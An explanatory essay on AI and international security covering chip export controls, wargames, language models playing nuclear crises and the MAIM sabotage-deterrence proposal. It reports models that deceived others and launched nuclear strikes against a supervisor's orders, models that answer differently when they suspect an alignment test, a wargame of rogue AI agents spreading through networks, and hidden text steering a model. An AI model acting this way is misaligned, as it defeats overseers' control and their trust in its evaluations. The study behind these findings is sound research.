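All governments have an interest in preventing such attacks, and Hendrycks and colleagues make this the second part of their strategy for superintelligence. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. They propose three kinds of control:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Governments would track shipments, check inventories and have manufacturers add features that reveal a chip's location. (Similar tracking might help to verify an international agreement.)
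- Information security means protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft.
- AI security means building models and services that detect and refuse malicious requests, much as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues model compute security on the control of enriched uranium, which exporting countries weigh before and after transport. The comparison depends on evidence that computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. The best chips are also easier to control than most goods because very few companies can make them.

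Chip controls are much better at slowing a rival government than at stopping a small group, even though Hendrycks and colleagues justify them mainly by the threat from small groups. The cost of a given level of AI performance falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. A trained model can also be copied, unlike uranium, so a terrorist group that downloads one does not need the thousands of chips that trained it.

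Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and would act to disable a project that threatened to create one. Controls strict enough to leave China far behind could therefore provoke the attack that the rest of their strategy tries to prevent.

### US export controls in late 2026

American policy openly targets China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A new Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November, treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Renting them in large numbers to Chinese companies now requires a licence, and cloud providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or cut off access.

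The rule also restricts sales of the chips themselves to outside companies' data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, and adds a licence requirement for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Customers have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to SemiAnalysis, which expects that Chinese laboratories may do more of their training at home and run the finished models abroad.

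Enforcement is a persistent problem. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of Nvidia chips, to find out whether American officials mishandled the case.

The policy is also inconsistent. The US has permitted sales of H200 chips to China, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the Trump administration over foreign sales. The government announced the rule in the week President Trump was due to visit China, and prepared for a Chinese response.

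Chinese leaders could reasonably see these controls as an attempt to secure a lasting American lead. Smuggling makes that prospect less alarming in practice, because China still gets some of the chips. It also means that strict controls harm the United States diplomatically without having their full effect.

### Restricting the models themselves

A developer can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Keeping the weights private also lets the company watch for and block dangerous requests.

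The US government went much further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had often sent such letters to chip companies, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone.

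The stated reason for the export controls was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). The government then allowed access for some trusted partners and lifted the controls altogether after more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

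Five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. Restricting a model therefore delays the spread of its abilities by months, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the lag as advance notice of what will soon be available without safeguards. Limiting access to trusted defenders uses that time well, but banning all foreigners wastes much of it because the ban also shuts out hospitals and power companies in friendly countries.

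Moonshot tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The company said this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous version had scored 33%, so other improvements raised the score far more than filtering lowered it. AISI found that the model did not refuse any of its hacking tasks.

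The result is disappointing, but the method has a political advantage over export controls. A company that makes its own public model less dangerous does not threaten a rival or appear to seek a monopoly. American and Chinese companies could both do it without either country falling behind, although each country would wonder whether the other's government had an unfiltered version. Stricter filtering might work better against biological weapons than against hacking, since a model can probably program well without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

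Neither the United States nor China has settled on rules for open-weight models. In the United States, a voluntary White House scheme reviews some closed models for cyber risks but reportedly leaves out open ones. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from releasing open weights, so an effective limit would need China's cooperation.

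There may be little time to arrange it. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could break into the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

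## What do wargames and simulations show about escalation?

No government has yet had to handle a crisis over AGI, so researchers invent such crises and watch how players respond. In a wargame, players play leaders or countries and make decisions as events unfold. A tabletop exercise is a simpler version in which players mainly discuss their decisions. Some studies use these methods to learn how people would behave in a crisis over AI. Others have AI systems play the leaders, because governments may come to rely on AI for advice in a crisis or let it act on its own.

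### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has adapted an old method, "The Day After", to AGI. It used the method to study nuclear proliferation and then, in 1995, to run six exercises about a conflict with Iran, which it describes in *Strategic Information Warfare*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current format of the game. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security, in a scenario set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players hear about a crisis, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action. In a second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and they reconsider their advice.

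In late 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The scenarios, one of them called Cyber Surprise, range from economic disruption to AI agents out of control. On its web page, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

### A Chinese moonshot

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about the race to AGI. US intelligence learns that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

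Players wanted to know whether either claim was believable. They often favoured investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. They disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted more aggressive action, taken so quickly that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

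Players with the same briefing drew opposite conclusions, which supports Jim Mitre's view that beliefs about AGI may matter as much as the technology. The exercise is weaker evidence of what would happen next. The scenario was based on the assumption that China is racing, which Rendall and colleagues doubt, and nobody played the Chinese government, so the American plans met no response.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with opposing teams. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's choice is evidence of how people with a background in policy or AI think under pressure, but the higher odds of invasion rest only on the moderator's theory of how China would react.

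### When the attacker might be China or an AI

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over driverless cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president before anyone knows who is responsible.

Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times in 2025. In every run the players' advice depended on whom they suspected, and the responses were incompatible:

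- If China did it, they considered it an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists did it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI was out of control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread.

The players also looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested protecting military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

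A rough calculation with invented figures shows when a government should take only these neutral measures and wait for better evidence. Suppose mobilising against China does 10 units of harm if China is innocent, asking for its help does 10 if it is guilty, and waiting does 3 in either case. Waiting is then the best choice if the chance that China did it is between 30% and 70%. Waiting does more harm if leaders expect another attack within days, and once that harm reaches 5 units, waiting is never better than acting on the likelier possibility. The players reasoned similarly, saying that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

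A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and their goals are unknown. In all four runs, players looked for ways to strike back, from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also agreed that they would need China's help, and thought a private channel to Beijing should exist before such a crisis. But they wanted ways to deter China and others from exploiting the emergency too. These aims are hard to combine because forces sent to deter China could look like preparations for an attack.

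The scenario reveals the cause after a week, which makes the problem easier than it might be in reality. The cause could also involve both China and an AI out of control. The agents might have escaped from a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese military unit might have released them and then lost control. The players saw part of this difficulty and asked for ways to trace the agents' owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

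Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts. The participants also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. Their discussions are good evidence of what information American officials would lack, but they cannot show how likely a president would be to blame the wrong attacker.

### An engineered pandemic

RAND's largest published set of exercises concerns biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

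Participants disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes the biological threat or merely adds to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. They also disagreed about what should justify retaliation. This matters for escalation because a state can't deter an act if its own leaders haven't decided how they would respond to it. Participants gave the highest priority to better disease monitoring and earlier warning of outbreaks, which would be useful whatever the cause of an outbreak.

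All these exercises tested American decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe and its partners ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France in 2026. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in an AI-related crisis.

### Early experiments with AI players

Research on how AI itself behaves in a crisis usually starts from two 2024 experiments. In one of them, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries that could negotiate, trade, arm themselves or attack one another. All five models escalated to some degree. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons, according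 to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

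These models are now very old, but better reasoning has not necessarily solved the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also describes 2025 work by Xu and colleagues on 12 later models, including some trained to reason at length before answering. Models in those simulations deceived others without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

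### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act. Only that player knew the action was unintended.

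Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited use on the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level, counting a game against itself as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical use | Threat of all-out strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
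| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Some of the 95% of games counted as reaching tactical nuclear use may be games in which a player threatened a massive attack but fired nothing. Payne's scale places tactical use at 450 points and a threat of all-out strikes at 850, and any move of 450 or more counts as crossing the nuclear threshold. The figures also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the program had escalated a less extreme choice, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

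GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost all four games against the other models, and it crossed the tactical threshold in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won six. In one game it trailed Claude until the second-to-last turn, then won by threatening all-out war. Payne suspects that the model's training to avoid harmful answers made it reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out, although nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

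Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. In about 650 moves, no player chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The game's design may be part of the reason. It had a winner and a loser, it gave one side's leader a reputation for taking risks, and some scenarios included a warning to players that their opportunity might not come again.

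The models did not treat accidents as a reason for caution either. After an accident of its own, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that it could exploit this impression. Human leaders might do the same, but they would also have reason to call the other side and explain what happened.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

GPT-5.2 looks far less dangerous in a later test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists, with different countries in the leading role. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended one of five responses, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending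 on the model.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they count. Payne counts games, and the two players together made about 31 decisions in an average game. Even if each decision carried only a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games (1 − 0.98^31) would include it. One aggressive move can also provoke another, which cannot happen when a model answers a single question. The benchmark is a better guide to what a model might recommend when an official asks it once, while the tournament is a better guide to what might happen if two models confronted each other repeatedly.

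Even a single answer can be unreliable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. The models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real differences in policy. Many answers about China, for example, cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

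Telling a model that it is being tested also changes its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers before the sentence was added, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models' answers afterward, mainly because the models gave less weight to success.

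Advanced models can often recognize a test without being told, so a reassuring result may show only how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model for military use. A wargame could also make a model look more prone to escalation than it would be in a real crisis, if the model treats nuclear war as a move in a game.

Comparing models with people would help show which results are peculiar to AI, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives six models the same briefings and choices as business students in four geopolitical simulations. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that human players have their own quirks, and that researchers should judge AI players against them rather than against perfection. However, students' choices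 may differ from those of presidents, and no experiment can recreate the fear of a real nuclear war.

### How automation could speed up a crisis

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two of them, the United States and China, affirmed the principle together in 2024. A leader could keep that promise and still depend on AI to detect an attack, interpret it and draw up the possible responses.

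Speed is part of the danger. Earlier warning of a missile launch would give leaders more time, but in a cyberattack or a drone battle, each side may feel it has to let machines respond without approval. If each side's systems answer an attack within a minute, and leaders need half an hour to meet, the systems could make 30 moves before anyone has decided whether to fight.

Leaders may also trust the machine too much, especially if it is usually right. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to check the identification, and they fired, killing both airmen. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a satellite warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

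A warning system that is nearly always right can still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis where the chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000 a day, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. But if the unusual activity of a crisis also makes false alarms ten times as common, the likelihood falls to 50%, and leaders who still assumed it was 91% would be much too ready to fire.

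AI advice may be less reliable on the questions leaders find hardest. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models often reasoned well about military and economic constraints, but were less reliable about politically ambiguous situations involving many parties. An adviser who asked a model only once would also miss how much its answer might vary.

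An enemy or a third party could raise the risk of escalation by manipulating the information AI receives. It might falsify sensor readings, as Stuxnet did in Iran, or plant a forged order where the other side will intercept it. Language models can also be manipulated through text hidden in a document, which can act as an instruction to the model that reads it. In the experiments by Jensen and colleagues, a few added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised one model's rate of nuclear recommendations by eight percentage points. This shows that a small amount of text might be enough, but not that an enemy could get it past a military system's defences, since the added sentences were in the question itself.

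### The Dead Hand

The best-known precedent for automated launch is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which went into service in the 1980s. Former Soviet officers have said that commanders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system could not reach the military leadership, it would give a small crew in a deep bunker the authority to launch. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

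On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic. Soviet planners considered a version with no crew but decided against it. The system could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not deter an American attack. It also depended on its sensors and on a few people who would have been cut off from their superiors, with little way to check whether a war had begun.

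Fear of a rival's AI could give governments a similar motive to automate, and they might also see automation as useful for making threats. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that suggest people may find a nuclear threat more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because the leader is less able to back down. If both sides in a crisis relied on such systems, neither could easily stop a war that began with a false alarm.

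North Korea has already moved some way in this direction. It has not promised to keep humans in control, as the seven states have, and a 2022 law requires it to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law refers to a plan decided in advance but doesn't make clear whether a machine or an officer would carry it out.

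## Can the threat of sabotage stop a bid for AI dominance?

Nuclear deterrence relies on threats to retaliate after an attack. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed threatening to act much earlier, to stop any state from building superintelligence alone. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that made a bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

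### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that no great power will tolerate a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. If the rival kept control of its AI, it could dominate every other country, and if it lost control, every country would be in danger. A government would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see which happened. It could choose from a ladder of methods:

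1. Espionage. Spies and hackers follow the rival's progress and look for weak points.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt a training run, so that the developers may blame a fault of their own.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker openly disables computers, or the power and cooling they depend on.
4. Physical attack. Drones, missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres and power supplies.
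5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

An attacker that starts near the bottom of the escalation ladder gives its rival time to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds rungs to the ladder, including the assassination of leading researchers. The top rung is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would kill few people directly but could wreck electronics across the continent.

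Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this escalation ladder predictable. States would tell one another which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also accept inspections, so that no state bombed a data centre that only ran consumer services.

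The proposal combines a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. The original paper held that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three writers said only that they "expect it will become the default regime". The weaker version is easier to defend. David Abecassis asked in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) why, apart from export controls, there was still no sign of such threats or sabotage. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.)

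The recommendation is that states keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another and make the resulting standoff safer. A government could accept the prediction but reject this advice. If it expected sabotage to lead to war, it might prefer to protect its data centres.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the situation in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The two arrangements differ in most of the features that matter for stability:

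| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project and, at the top of the ladder, other targets |
| Moment of action | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What a state has to detect | Missile launches, which satellites and radars can see | Progress in research, much of it inside private computers |
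| Target's chance of recovery | Almost none | Good, within months or a few years |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four: an obvious red line, visible warning, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They also doubt that a state could still strike back after an attack by advanced AI, that sabotage would reliably succeed, and that AI would stay under its owner's control as nuclear weapons do.

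Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these are the wrong standards. They argue that a state carrying out a MAIM threat acts first, so it does not need to survive an attack. A developer that fears sabotage may also hold back without knowing who would do it, so the threat can work even if the attacker could not be identified. They expect less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, since it only has to hold for some years, until governments can check on one another more reliably.

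In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja published a comparison of MAIM to the American campaign to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call that campaign preemption, though by the usual definitions its attacks would be preventive. The comparison looks weaker now, because by the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

Their reply about attribution also conflicts with another part of their case. They write that if talks fail, states can use early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival knows that it was sabotaged, and by whom. An engineer who finds a ruined training run may suspect a bug, a disgruntled colleague, China or Russia. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project, but it sends no clear message, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

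### Can rivals see each other's progress?

A state has to notice a bid for dominance before it can sabotage it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two possible mistakes. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, concludes that superintelligence is near, and attacks. In a false negative, American spies miss a new kind of model and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

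Arnold thinks both mistakes are likely because chips, computing power and data centres, which are the easiest things to count, are unreliable guides to progress. Better algorithms can matter as much as these. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and AI developers with R1, a model it had built with far less computing power than American companies used. Intelligence services would also have to watch many laboratories at once, some of them working across several sites, and each government would have reason to spread false information about its own laboratories.

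Closer monitoring causes problems too. A spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to match that progress, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They also expect the decisive stage to be slow enough to detect. In this stage, which they call an intelligence recursion, AI does all the research needed to produce better AI. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after the recursion begins.

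A recursion of that length would leave time to react only if outsiders noticed it near the beginning. They could see a huge data centre from space, but not whether its chips were serving customers or running AI systems that do AI research. A company could switch some chips from one task to the other in a day, without new construction. Arnold's objection has become stronger since 2025 because the leading American companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

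### Where is the red line?

Abecassis bases a checklist for deterrence on earlier work by Michael Mazarr of RAND. The deterring state needs a red line that its rival must cross to do the unwanted thing, and it must be able to monitor that line and explain it. It also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must exceed what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must be a government that weighs harms against gains.

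Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Abecassis thinks this is far too late, because such a fleet may be close to a decisive weapon. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. It might also cross the line unintentionally, since a model built for programming will also be good at much of AI research.

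METR's study of Anthropic supports this criticism. AI was gradually taking over the company's research, but even evaluators with access to internal data could give only an uncertain estimate of how much it had sped up the work, and a foreign government would find that even harder to estimate.

Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this reasoning circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat it is using to obtain them. The state might instead have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. That would be blackmail, which governments have good reason to resist.

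Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no one has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

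They are right that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. But both sides can recognise a blackout or an incursion by a fighter jet once it has happened, whereas in AI research they may disagree about whether anything has happened. A developer could not know which experiment to avoid, and its rival could not be sure that the developer had avoided it.

Abecassis would therefore move the line back to something visible, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would mean deterring the development of advanced AI altogether and giving up some of its benefits for a time. It resembles the international moratorium that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

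### Would anyone believe the threat?

Karl Mueller, Michael Mazarr and Iskander Rehman of RAND criticised MAIM in a 2025 commentary, and Mazarr has since restated their case. They do not find the threat of sabotage credible because there are too many targets and too little reliable intelligence, which is also why Mazarr doubts a preventive attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines work, but if it deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres.

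The objection is much weaker for the lower rungs. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence services and military hackers routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and need no theory of superintelligence to do so. Because the laboratories' security is weak, a threat to interfere secretly with a rival's project is easy to believe, though it may not be enough to stop the project.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a government would gain G from a successful bid for superintelligence and lose L if sabotage stopped it, compared with never making the bid. If q is the chance that sabotage works, the government is better off holding back when

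q > G / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 1, sabotage must have at least a 91% chance of success to deter the bid. If threatening wider punishment raises L to 10, a 50% chance is enough. A state can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening wider punishment, but that threat is harder to believe and more likely to start a war. Abecassis describes this as a shift from deterrence by denial to the more dangerous deterrence by punishment.

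Rehman and colleagues raise the problem that a government loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked. If it loses nothing else in an attack, L in the formula is close to zero, and even a small chance of success makes defiance worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The threat would push the rival towards safer methods than a recursion and force it to divert money and time from research to defences. If it fortified its laboratories and refused to negotiate, other states would also have clearer evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it gives up much of the promise of deterrence, which was that nobody would dare to attempt dominance.

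### Does MAIM create a hair trigger?

Mutual assured destruction is stable partly because a state whose submarines can retaliate after an attack need not act on an uncertain warning. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose the ability to act, because a rival with superintelligence could block any later attack. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to make one, and he and his RAND colleagues expected the result to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

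Arnold argues that each side knows the other will attack if it believes superintelligence is near, so a government that is close to success, or merely looks close, may attack first to protect its own project.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this danger exists in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. They are partly right, because the commitment problem gives a declining state a motive to attack even without a written doctrine, and a government that knows its rival's likely response is less likely to stumble into war.

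But under MAIM, states would have to go beyond acknowledging the danger and prepare attacks on one another's data centres in peacetime, while leaving their own exposed. This would also make the data centres easier targets for terrorists and third countries. Delaney lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that someone who favours MAIM might adopt. That would be hard to reconcile with the recommendation in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep model weights out of terrorists' hands.

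*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium. This cannot be right if the game has a finite number of players and choices, because such a game always has at least one equilibrium when players may choose at random. But the only equilibrium may be one in which a developer sometimes makes a secret bid and its rival sometimes attacks without proof. That outcome is common in games where one side can cheat and the other cannot easily check, and it would be a poor kind of stability between nuclear powers.

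### How long would an attack delay a programme?

The largest AI projects are vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that these projects' data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. But the value of an attack to the attacker depends mainly on how quickly the victim could recover.

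*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates this with a model that combines forecasts of computing power with the AI Futures Project's assumptions about software progress. The model assumes that the victim keeps racing and builds data centres on schedule. Under those assumptions, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing AI chips delays superintelligence surprisingly little, because the country adds more computing power each year than the year before, through both more and better chips.

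Suppose, as a simplified example with invented figures, that a country's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the country regains its old total in about eight months. It reaches ten times that total only about five weeks later than it would have without the attack.

If the attacker also destroys enough factories to cut the supply of new chips by 90%, the country has only a tenth of the chips it had planned at any given time, which puts it about two and a half years behind until the factories recover. In the full model too, the peak delay from attacks on chip factories is nearly ten times as long as the peak delay from attacks on data centres. However, attacks on factories work best early, before the country has installed the chips it needs, which is also when there is least evidence that an attack is necessary.

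The victim can recover some of the lost time by moving chips from other users to its leading company. If that company had 30% of the country's chips before the attack and the government gives it 90% of those that survive, the delay in the simplified example falls from 2.5 years to about 1.3. In the full model, reallocating chips nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. A blockade of Taiwan could even speed up American AI, if it frightened the government into giving the leading company more chips than it would otherwise have had.

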